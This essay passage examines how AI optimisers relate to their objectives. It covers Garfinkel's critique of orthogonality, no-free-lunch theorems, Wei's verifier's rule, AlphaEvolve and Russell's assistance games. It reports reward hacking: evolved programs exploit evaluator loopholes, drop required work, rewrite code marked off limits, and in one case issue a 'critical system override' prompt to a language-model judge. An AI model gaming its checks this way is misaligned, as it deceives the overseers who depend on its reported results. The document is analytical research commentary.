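These critics needn't reject the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle pursue almost any goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, illustrates the idea with aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, so a machine that pursued paperclips for their own sake need not be stupid or broken. But the thesis is about which machines are possible, and the article explicitly does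 not extend it to every design or every way of building an agent. This leaves open how goals and abilities arise in practice.

### Thermostats, chess and dusty sofas

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the name *process orthogonality thesis* to the stronger claim that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are separate processes. He argues against it in the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He disputes the view that AI capabilities advance independently of work on goals, so that researchers must learn to specify goals before the capabilities become dangerous. If the two are a single process, researchers face much less of a deadline.

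Garfinkel uses "goal" loosely. A system has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to do X. By that standard, a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a steady temperature. Its maker fits a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current at a certain point. This one step gives the thermostat both the goal and the ability to achieve it, so it never has the ability without the goal.

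He thinks the same holds for more complicated systems. The rules and search procedures that programmers wrote for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, made it act as if it wanted to win and also made it good at winning. He also gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game by reinforcement learning. Such systems act more or less at random at first, so there is no point in describing them as trying to do anything. As the rewards accumulate, they become more competent and start to look as if they have goals. Similarly, no one can sort the mutations that produced the human brain into those for intelligence and those for goals.

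Garfinkel's main example is a robot that cleans houses. Suppose a programmer rewards it, in simulation, for reducing the amount of dust. The robot learns to throw out dusty valuables and rip open sofa cushions for the dust inside. The programmer can add a rule about what to keep, but no simple line of code separates a pile of junk mail from a pile of old love letters. Garfinkel concludes that developers won't have a robot that anyone would buy until they have better ways of conveying what people want, such as learning from human ratings or from watching people clean.

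The interviewer, Howie Lempel, asked whether this works only because a cleaning robot has such a narrow job. Garfinkel replied that generality comes in degrees. The robot could also take shopping orders, then manage its owner's calendar, then help plan military invasions. He sees no reason why adding tasks would separate the two processes.

The brain is an awkward example for Garfinkel. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people use contraception and sometimes die for causes. Their goals and abilities developed together, but the goals still differed from what selection rewarded. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, have used this comparison to argue that trained AI systems may also end up with goals other than the one their training rewards. Garfinkel says he doesn't really understand why they expect this.

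Garfinkel's other examples have a plainer limitation. The robot gets better at removing dust as it gets more destructive, so its capability is tied to an objective that the programmer got wrong. In the story, the furniture is safe only because the programmer watches the simulation and decides not to sell the robot. Much of Garfinkel's case therefore depends on people noticing such behaviour.

### One algorithm, many games

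A reader who questioned Garfinkel online raised a counterexample, the AI company DeepMind's work on Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports using the same network design, learning algorithm and settings on seven games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The only exception was that the program processed every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the lasers' blinking made them invisible at the usual interval. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, an algorithm that keeps the same settings across a wider range of tasks, including two- and three-dimensional worlds, with either camera images or readings of a body's position as input.

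*Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one Atari game could not play another. The researchers had to train a new network for each game, so the general ability was less cleanly separated from the many goals than it looks. Similarly, in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), OpenAI reused the training system behind OpenAI Five to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a chosen position, but the hand's controller had to learn its job in its own simulation.

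Garfinkel accepts that some research, such as work on better hardware, helps people build capable systems of many kinds. He also wouldn't be surprised if someone could put a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code and get a program that tries to lose. It would probably be worse at losing than the original was at winning, but it might still be pretty capable. But he maintains that when somebody trains a new agent, its goals and capabilities take shape together.

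The two sides mostly describe different activities. Improving a method, for example with a faster chip or a better learning rule, raises the scores people can reach on many objectives, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Training a particular system produces a skill and an apparent goal together. Garfinkel is right about training, but the claim that search advances on many objectives at once is about methods, and the Atari results support it. A firm with a bad objective can immediately use a better algorithm to train a more capable system for that objective.

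The Atari work also partly supports the critics, because the method ran on seven games without modification partly because the researchers had adjusted the objectives to suit it. Scores in some games run much higher than in others, which makes it hard to use one learning rate for all of them. During training, the researchers therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because hitting a 200-point target then earned the same reward as hitting a 10-point one.

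### The no-free-lunch theorem

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that search power exists apart from particular objectives. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered black-box methods in the strict sense, which see only scores, and counted only distinct candidates. They proved that any two such methods perform equally well when one averages over every possible objective on a fixed, finite set of candidates. In symbols,

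$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two methods, $d$ is the list of scores that a method sees in its first $m$ evaluations, and the sum runs over all possible objectives $f$. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen must then come out equal as well.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, A, B and C, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible functions. Suppose two people are looking for a 1, and each can check only two inputs. One checks A and then B, and the other checks C and then B.

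| Outputs at A, B, C | Finds a 1 with A, then B | Finds a 1 with C, then B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |

Each of them succeeds on six of the eight functions. A rule that used the first result to choose the second input would do no better. Whichever input it checks first, it finds a 1 on four of the functions. On the other four, the values at the two unchecked inputs cover every combination of 0 and 1, so checking either input finds a 1 on two more.

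One order can do better than another if some of the functions never occur. Suppose the outputs never fall from left to right, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. Then checking C and B succeeds on three of the four, while checking A and B succeeds on only two. The order that starts with C does better because it suits these functions. Its advantage is offset by the other four functions, where it succeeds on three and the other order succeeds on all four.

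Wolpert and Macready show that, in general, how well a method performs depends on how closely it matches the probabilities of the objectives it might face. They add that knowing the objectives have *some* structure isn't enough, because someone has to know what the structure is and choose the method accordingly. A person who knew only that four of the eight functions never occur, without knowing which four, would have no reason to start with C rather than A.

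The strongest form of the objection is that every optimiser contains assumptions about its objectives, and nobody can improve "search" in the abstract. Averaged over all possible objectives, a method that always moves to a worse neighbour finds the maximum just as well as one that always moves to a better neighbour.

The weak point of this argument is that it averages over all possible objectives with equal weight. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) himself says that this weighting is a tool for proving results and that the theorems shouldn't be read as advocating it. Nearly all possible objectives are noise. With only 100 candidates and outputs of 0 or 1, there are about $10^{30}$ functions, and most look like a record of coin tosses.

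Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the theorem applies to a smaller set of equally likely objectives exactly when the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another objective in the set. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. In delivery routing, for example, two routes that share most of their roads have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths among the routes at random would usually give lengths that match no possible map.

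McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, argues that general-purpose methods such as evolutionary search are already specialised, because researchers have spent decades keeping the ones that worked on problems they cared about and dropping the rest. He quotes a researcher named English: "Hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems." One method could therefore beat random search on vehicle routing, engineering design and everything else that people want to optimise, and do worse than random search on functions that nobody cares about. McDermott thinks it unlikely that any existing method is that good, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

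Research on prediction, rather than search, provides some evidence that real problems share structure. In the version of the theorem for prediction, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right on average across all possible yes-or-no problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged the rows into images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the researchers proved guarantees for these networks that accounted for most of their accuracy on new data. Their explanation is that real data tends to be simple, meaning that a short computer program can reproduce it, and that neural networks favour simple patterns.

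Simplicity doesn't help as much with search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, weighted each objective by roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An objective whose program is ten bits longer then counts about a thousandth as much. Under this weighting some methods do beat others at finding the maximum, but no computable method does much better than random. One can see the difficulty in an objective that equals 1 at the millionth candidate and 0 everywhere else. It is very simple to describe, and yet none of the zeros offers a clue about where to look. Practical optimisers must be relying on something more specific, such as the tendency of similar candidates to have similar scores. (They also seldom need the exact maximum.)

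The theorem rules out an optimiser that is good at everything, but it allows one that is good at most things people would ask of it. It also offers little reassurance about wrong objectives, because a wrong objective usually has the same kind of structure as the right one, as it did in Dantzig's diet problem.

### What generality costs

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more practical version of this objection in *Orthogonality is expensive*. He distinguishes "orthogonality in design", which means that people could build a system for any goal, from "orthogonality at runtime", which means that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. His objection concerns the second, which he thinks takes too many resources to be the normal case.

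A system that could accept any objective would have three separate parts: a world model to predict what each action leads to, a reward function to rank those outcomes, and a planner that uses both to choose an action. Its owner could replace the reward function without changing the other two. But planning afresh at every step takes a huge amount of computation, so developers often train a network to go straight from a situation to an action. This takes much less computation to run, but it builds the planning for one particular reward into the network, which may do very badly under another. The early Atari-playing systems also had no separate world model. They learned only what mattered for the score in one game, and nobody could recover anything else about the game from them afterwards.

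A bus driver who knows one route by heart needs less training than a taxi driver who has learned the whole city, and she never has to work out which way to go, but she can't take passengers anywhere off her route. Millidge expects AI systems to fall at various points between these extremes. He thinks that exactly how much extra training and deliberation generality requires will determine whether the future has a few general systems or a great many specialised ones.

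He treats this as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. That seems too strong, because the theorem concerns all possible objectives, whereas a useful general system needs to handle only the goals people might plausibly give it. If those goals have a lot in common, learning many of them may be only moderately harder than learning one. A commenter on the post makes this point about foundation models (large models trained on very broad data), arguing that they can pursue any goal that is plausible given that data, which covers roughly the goals a human might have. The same chatbot can draft a wedding speech and then fix a spreadsheet without being retrained, whereas the Atari networks could not switch goals at runtime.

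Even where Millidge is right about efficiency, specialisation doesn't protect against a bad objective, and it may make one harder to fix. An owner who finds a mistake in a separate reward function can replace that function and keep the world model and planner, but if the objective is built into the whole network, the owner has to retrain the network.

### Whether customers would notice

That leaves the people who decide what to build and buy. Garfinkel points out that engineers don't choose designs at random. If an aeroplane has ten windows, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of open and closed have at least one window open, but that is no reason to expect planes to fly that way. Likewise, most conceivable goals for a powerful AI system might be terrible, but that is little evidence of which goals developers will actually give one. He also expects progress to be fairly gradual, so that people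 learn from AI systems' small failures before any system could fail in a very large way.

The cleaning robot is an ideal case for this argument because anyone can see a torn cushion, the damage appears right away, and it is easy to undo in a simulation. OpenAI's reversed reward was nearly as good a case, since the obscene output made the bug obvious. The copying summariser from the same project was a weaker case, because a firm relying on the labellers' ratings would have thought the product was excellent.

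Garfinkel himself raises a harder case, an AI system that plans cities, which he credits to Paul Christiano. Crude training methods would produce plans so bad that nobody would use them, and very good methods would produce the plans people wanted. He worries about an "unhappy valley" in between, where the system behaves much as a human planner would but its plans are subtly wrong in ways that nobody can detect. A plan might leave too few sites for schools in a district full of young couples. The mistake would become obvious in about five years, when all the land would already have houses on it.

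Lempel adds that a product can be reliable enough to sell but not reliable enough to be safe. A cleaning robot that behaves well on 99% of days will misbehave on three or four days a year. If it puts the books back in the wrong order on those days, its owner probably won't mind. If it starts a fire, the harm is serious, and a customer learns very little about that risk from a perfect first month.

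Whoever notices a problem must also be able to do something about it. A robot that blew all the dust through the window into a neighbour's garden would score well and please its owner, and the neighbour, who is not a customer, would have little influence over the manufacturer. Garfinkel grants that some people may want a system with a narrow and destructive objective, in which case commercial pressure does not help. A complaint may also lead only to a patch that moves the problem, as Dantzig's limit on bran did.

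All of these cases are imaginary except the ones from OpenAI and Dantzig. Neither Garfinkel nor the people who raise problems with his view give a record of products that firms withdrew or corrected. Still, failures that are quick, visible and reversible, and that fall on the buyer, must make up a large share of what goes wrong with ordinary products. In those cases people check the objective by using the product, so the prediction that checking will fall behind search looks wrong, though it looks much more plausible for city plans.

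### Knowing what the user means

The older scheduling program had the same inputs for both clinics, so it couldn't detect that one was an emergency department. An optimiser built on a language model can recognise this if it reads the words "emergency department", and it could object to the schedule. Its inputs for the two clinics differ, so it need not treat them the same way.

In 2020 Garfinkel doubted stories in which a machine is told to "maximise paperclip production" and takes the request literally, with disastrous results. He couldn't see how developers would build such a machine. If they trained it on examples of people carrying out requests, those people would have used common sense. If they trained it on human ratings, the raters would reward sensible interpretations. To get a machine that literal, they might have to train it on films in which characters horribly misunderstand their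 instructions. He has mostly been right about today's chatbots, at least on everyday requests.

But knowing what somebody wants is different from pursuing it. Arbital describes a paperclip-making machine that can predict very accurately what people will say about right and wrong. The predictions don't change its aim, because it chooses actions based on how many paperclips will result. It could even use them to work out when pretending to be nice would lead to more paperclips. Many people also understand aims they don't share. A good tax adviser, for example, may find a loophole in a law because she understands exactly what the law was meant to achieve.

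In a small real example, OpenAI's sign error, the reward model retained everything it had learned about the labellers' tastes, and training used that knowledge to find the text they would like least.

Whether a language model acts on its understanding therefore depends on what its training rewarded. A model that has learned by imitating helpful people will probably try to do what the user meant, as those people did. Further reinforcement learning on a score rewards whatever raises the score, and researchers have found language models taking shortcuts that their users would plainly reject. One commenter on Millidge's post expects this to matter more over time, arguing that chatbots are fairly easy to align with friendly human values because being friendly is close to their job, and that systems trained to succeed at long-term plans will be harder to align.

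The model's knowledge can be useful even if one doesn't trust the model to act on it. Before running its scheduler, a hospital could describe the objective to a language model and ask what would go wrong if the average wait became as short as possible. The hospital would rely on the model only for an honest answer to that question. A doctor could check the answer and would still decide who goes first.

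## The case that search spreads only where results can be scored

Garfinkel's two imaginary machines, the cleaning robot and the city planner, differ in how soon anyone can score their work. A simulator can measure the dust in a room thousands of times an hour, but it may take five years to find out that a city plan left too few sites for schools. Some AI researchers think this difference matters more than anything about the optimiser. Even a method that can run on any objective does little good without an evaluator that is fast, reliable and cheap to run, so search spreads where one exists.

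People who make this argument mostly offer it as a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not as a reply to the worry about unchecked objectives. It still bears on that worry, because if optimisers make progress only where people can score the results, they may not spread to areas where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

### The verifier's rule

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, starts from the fact that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other things are far easier to propose than to check. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

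People can shift this balance by doing some work in advance. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough test cases, a computer can check any number of attempts at the same problem.

Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He called this the "verifier's law" and later the "verifier's rule". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The table shows how they apply to the diet and to another of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size.

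| Property | Packing 11 hexagons | A new diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | A smaller outer hexagon is better | People may care about weight, long life or enjoyment |
| Fast to verify: a check takes seconds | A computer measures the packing at once | A trial takes years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at the same time | Thousands of packings, on more computers | Every diet needs its own volunteers |
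| Low noise: the score tracks the quality of the solution | The measurement is nearly exact | People differ, and they cheat on diets |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions | Any two sizes can be compared | Many diets would come out too close to rank |

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information. An evaluator that takes one second per candidate can score 86,400 candidates a day on a single computer, while one that takes a day, as a laboratory test might, can score only one.

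Wei's evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of them are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with the solved ones, so it can't show by itself that AI solved those benchmarks because they were easy to verify.

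Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a similar view in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He thinks the best predictor of whether AI will master a task is how far the AI can "practice" it. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin, efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one.

Wei's list requires the score to track the quality of the solution, whereas Karpathy's requires only that an automated process give a reward. An optimiser can work when only Karpathy's conditions are met. For example, OpenAI's training run with the sign of the reward reversed met all three of his conditions and produced obscene text.

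### Checkable and open-ended work

If the evaluator matters most, AI models should improve quickly at work that a computer can check and slowly at work that it can't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two. They have begun to test AI agents on long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

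METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is known for a chart of the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people need for them. In the original version, that length doubled every four months. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse at work that calls for judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

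The result about designing tests is small but relevant, because models that could write good tests might help relieve the shortage of evaluators. People have also hoped for a more general solution. In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would make reinforcement learning work in every field, but The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported in April 2026 that nothing concrete had appeared.

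This evidence fits the verifier's rule but doesn't establish it. Progress in coding could also be explained by the vast amount of published code that models can learn from, and by AI companies' strong commercial reasons to work on coding first. The critic of Christiano's essay made a similar point about data. The rejected papers are also a single set of results, so they can't show the trend that the word "growing" describes. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise as models improve.

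### How AlphaEvolve works

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in May of that year. It is an evolutionary search in which the candidates are computer programs and a language model supplies the mutations. A run goes like this:

1. The user writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a program and returns a score. The user also supplies a simple starting program and any advice in plain English.
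2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and passes them to a language model, which writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The higher-scoring programs go into the pool for the next round, and the process returns to step 2.

Calls to a language model are slow and expensive, so users often have AlphaEvolve improve programs that search for an answer rather than programs that state one. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One call to the model can then set off a cheap search through millions of possibilities.

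The kissing problem is a good example. The problem is to find the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the maximum, but the best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The evaluator for this is very simple and contains no instructions for finding an arrangement. It places every outer ball so that it touches the central one, then adds up the depths of any overlaps between outer balls. A total of zero means that the arrangement works. Because of rounding, the researchers accepted a total below about $10^{-20}$ and then used a mathematical argument to turn it into an exact solution.

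### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, one of them the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the rest.

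Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert in the right area might have found any one result in a few months, but that his team got comparable results in a day or two, often outside their own fields. One problem was about routing traffic on a ring-shaped network, for which an earlier researcher had checked hundreds of millions of cases. The team spent hours on it instead of weeks.

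Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve excels when the score is smooth, meaning that a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score, but sometimes struggles when it isn't. One of their problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of pairs that touch, is not smooth. Two cylinders touch only if their centre lines are exactly 2 apart, so a pair at 2.1 and a pair at 2.01 both score zero, even though the second is much closer. The researchers instead added up the squared errors, which are 0.01 and 0.0001 for those two pairs. With this score, AlphaEvolve reduced the total error to about $10^{-23}$ in two hours, which was small enough for mathematicians to prove with known techniques that an exact solution exists. With eight cylinders, it could not get below 0.003.

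The cylinder problem had most of Wei's properties from the start, since everyone agrees what touching means and a computer can check it immediately. But someone still had to devise a score that a search could improve step by step.

Subject knowledge also made a large difference. Another problem asks how many points one can choose on a 64-by-64 grid without any three of them forming an isosceles triangle. The record was 110, and the researchers who set it suspected that 112 was possible but had not found it after many months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best arrangements were probably close to symmetrical, with most points near the edge of the grid, and after a few days it found 112. For a different problem they told it only that a construction of a certain size was possible, and its results improved immediately. They report that it always did much better when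 the person using it was an expert on the problem.

The evaluator was the same with and without the advice, so the supply of evaluators can't be the only factor. AlphaEvolve also struggled with number theory, even with hints from experts, although those problems had scores too. Wei's rule allows for this by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve", but that condition makes the rule hard to disprove, because anyone can say that an unsolved problem may have no solution.

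### The cheating phenomenon

Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited a loophole in the evaluator instead of finding a real solution. AI researchers usually call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way that the people who set the objective would reject.

Some of the loopholes arose because the evaluator tested only separate points when a condition had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1. A computer can't test infinitely many points, so a programmer might have it test 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ is zero at all eleven points, so it passes, although it is negative everywhere in between. Hardly anyone would propose such a function by accident, but if negative values between the test points improve the score, a search that keeps whatever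 scores best will tend to find something like it.

The moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor, had a similar weakness. AlphaEvolve described the movement as a series of positions, and a sofa that fit at each position could still pass through a wall between them. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa it could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times (Tao 2025, *math discovery at scale*). With that evaluator, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. It also found a three-dimensional sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs.

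Another task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated two distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners so close together that the differences in distance were too small for the computer to detect. The researchers then changed the score to penalise very short sides. With the new score, the system found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

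In the first problem the team tried, the system always ended up proposing a wildly irregular function for which the evaluator's method of calculating areas gave wrong results. The researchers could tell because the scores exceeded 0.411, an upper bound that mathematicians had already proved. Few objectives outside mathematics have a proven limit like this.

Language models were particularly easy to exploit as evaluators. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write questions for three guards, one of whom always lies, to find out which door hid a $110 prize. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, but it won only $83 on average because the models made mistakes on convoluted questions, so it spent many rounds rewording them. Readers commenting on Tao's post quoted the version that earned the full $110, which claimed a "critical system override" and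 ordered the guard to tell the truth.

An evaluator can also fail to measure the goal even when the optimiser doesn't cheat. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works on a square grid of any size, but they scored it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36 or 2,025. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those grids, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

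### Repairing evaluators in 2026

Other groups have since built similar systems and run into the same trouble in software engineering. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on tasks that researchers in the field commonly use. In one task, a program has to schedule 100 transactions to finish as soon as possible, and its score is 1,000,000 / (finishing time + 1). The evaluator checked that a schedule contained no transaction twice, but not that it contained all 100. One system's best program scheduled only one transaction and finished at time 46, for a score of 21,277.

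Only one system's best program scheduled every transaction. It finished at time 227 and scored 4,386. The third system's best program scored 4,973, but it dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one of its three workloads. Anyone would investigate a score nearly five times that of the program that scheduled everything, but a score 13% higher looks like ordinary progress. Even the blatant cheat behind the nearly fivefold score appeared in only two of its system's 40 runs, so a researcher who ran that system once, as many do, would probably have missed it.

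*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about what a language model should keep in its working memory when space is short. Two of the evolved rules kept everything, because the evaluator did not check that the number of items kept matched the space available. The researchers added the check, repaired both programs and ran the tests again. In another case, the search rewrote code that a comment had marked as off limits, which also resulted in keeping everything, and the researchers discarded the result.

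In *Harmony Harness* (2026), researchers evolved the software that surrounds a coding agent. One variant got a perfect score on 30 tasks, with every program working and every attack blocked, while the original software scored 46.7 out of 100. The perfect score was an artefact, and none of the security carried over to new tasks. The researchers decided to judge security only on tasks the search had not used.

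Users of AlphaEvolve describe this as routine. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user reports that the system created a new type of list and changed the meaning of "length". Another comment was that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". AlphaEvolve's developers had listed common loopholes in a prompt that a language model used to criticise each set-up before the search began. This caught many problems, but new ones still often appeared during runs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second AI agent that reads each program after it passes the evaluator and bars suspected cheats from producing offspring, because one cheat with an inflated score can otherwise become the ancestor of most later programs.

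Having an evaluator is therefore a matter of degree. The researchers in these cases had a fast, automatic score from the beginning, and a good part of their work was finding out what it failed to check.

### Whether the generality of the method matters

Some of the 67 problems had usable scores for decades before AlphaEvolve. If progress depended only on having an evaluator, specialised methods should already have found the new records, so AlphaEvolve's generality presumably helped.

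An experiment from September 2026 seems at first to support this. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, built a miniature version of AlphaEvolve in about 400 lines of code and ran it overnight on a home computer. The task was to fit circles of different sizes into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. A checker that shared no code with the packing program rejected any overlap. The system beat ten published records by 2.4% to 5.4%, using $27.72 in language-model fees.

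However, Sander's table of results shows that the starting program had beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything. That program combined a standard gradient-based method with linear programming. The language model's changes then raised the total score over 12 targets by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98. The old records were probably weak because few people had tried hard at those sizes. A public table of records and an exact way to check entries made it easy for someone to try, as the verifier's rule would predict.

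Other evidence favours generality more clearly. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports that AlphaEvolve outperformed AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind designed specifically for matrix multiplication. The reinforcement-learning algorithm DreamerV3, in the version *Nature* published in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Vizier, a much older internal service at Google, helps teams tune the settings of their systems. A team reports a score for each setting it tries, and Vizier suggests what to try next, whatever the score measures.

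AlphaEvolve has spread quickly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in DNA sequencing, electricity grids, chip design and delivery routing, where one logistics firm improved the efficiency of its routes by 10.4%. An earlier improvement to scheduling in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The company chose to publicise these successes, so we can learn little from them about how often the system fails. But they fit the verifier's rule, because people already measured sequencing errors, route lengths and computing time. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, expected in 2025 that AlphaEvolve would apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can present as problems to solve with code.

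The two explanations are compatible. A general method makes searching take little work, so most of the remaining work is in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues note that for one of their problems they only had to prepare the evaluator and the prompt, and could leave the optimisation to AlphaEvolve. Tao adds that the team could often adapt an evaluator from one problem to similar ones, which helps explain why they could move the system so easily between them. As in the five-step argument, people adopt general methods because these are easy to apply to new problems, but they apply them first where a score is already available or easy to write.

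### Easy to score and still wrong

In mathematics, the stated objective is often nearly the same as the intended goal. A valid arrangement of 593 balls was exactly what the researchers wanted, so once they had closed the loopholes in the evaluator, there was little left to validate. A delivery firm that closes every loophole in its evaluator can reliably measure the length of its routes, but more work on the code won't show whether shorter routes are what its drivers and customers need.

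The lack of a good evaluator doesn't keep optimisers out of an area either, because people can build a substitute. When OpenAI wanted good summaries, it optimised predicted votes, and social media companies optimise clicks. Christiano's worry about measurable goals is largely about such substitutes. In Karpathy's terms, they make a task rewardable, which is enough for the search to begin.

A defender of the verifier's rule could answer that a poor substitute score lacks Wei's low-noise property because it doesn't track quality. That is a fair reading, but it turns the rule into a claim about where search gives good results. If the rule instead predicts where people will use search, the score only has to seem good enough at the start.

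How easily a diet can be verified depends on the objective chosen. Wei counts a new diet among the things that are hard to verify because his objective is whether it would benefit people. Dantzig's version was almost perfectly verifiable because his computer could score any diet instantly, but the highest-scoring diet included 500 gallons of vinegar.

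## The case for optimisers that treat the stated objective as uncertain

Dantzig treated his formula for fullness as a first attempt at stating what he wanted, so when a menu looked wrong, he concluded that the formula had left something out. His computer optimised the formula as if it were complete. Stuart Russell thinks machines should treat objectives as Dantzig did. He accepts that an ordinary optimiser can't tell a right objective from a wrong one, and he blames people for giving the machine the objective as the definition of success, when it is only evidence about the intended goal.

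### Russell's three principles

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for building machines differently:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, requests, commands, permissions, inaction and even the things people make. Writing down an objective is therefore also behaviour for the machine to interpret. The usual approach of giving the machine a fixed objective becomes the special case in which people can specify everything relevant, as they can in chess.

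Uncertainty about the objective only matters if the machine can learn more about it. Suppose a robot assigns a 70% probability to its owner wanting tea and 30% to her wanting coffee. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, so making tea is worth 7 on average and making coffee 3. If the robot can't find out more, it may as well have a fixed objective that scores tea at 7 and coffee at 3. If it can ask her, it can get 10 every time. A robot with the fixed scores has no reason to ask, because no answer would change them. Russell suggests in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers may have neglected uncertainty about objectives for so long because, in the standard problems they studied, the machine never received further evidence about the objective.

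Russell applies the same idea to the reward in reinforcement learning. A capable enough machine that maximises reward could do best by forcing a person to press the "good" button all day. But if the machine treats a button press only as evidence about what the person wants, forcing her to press it gains the machine nothing and ruins its evidence.

### How an assistance game works

An *assistance game* is a mathematical version of the three principles. In the simplest version, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the person's intended goal, represented by $\theta$, which the person knows and the machine doesn't.
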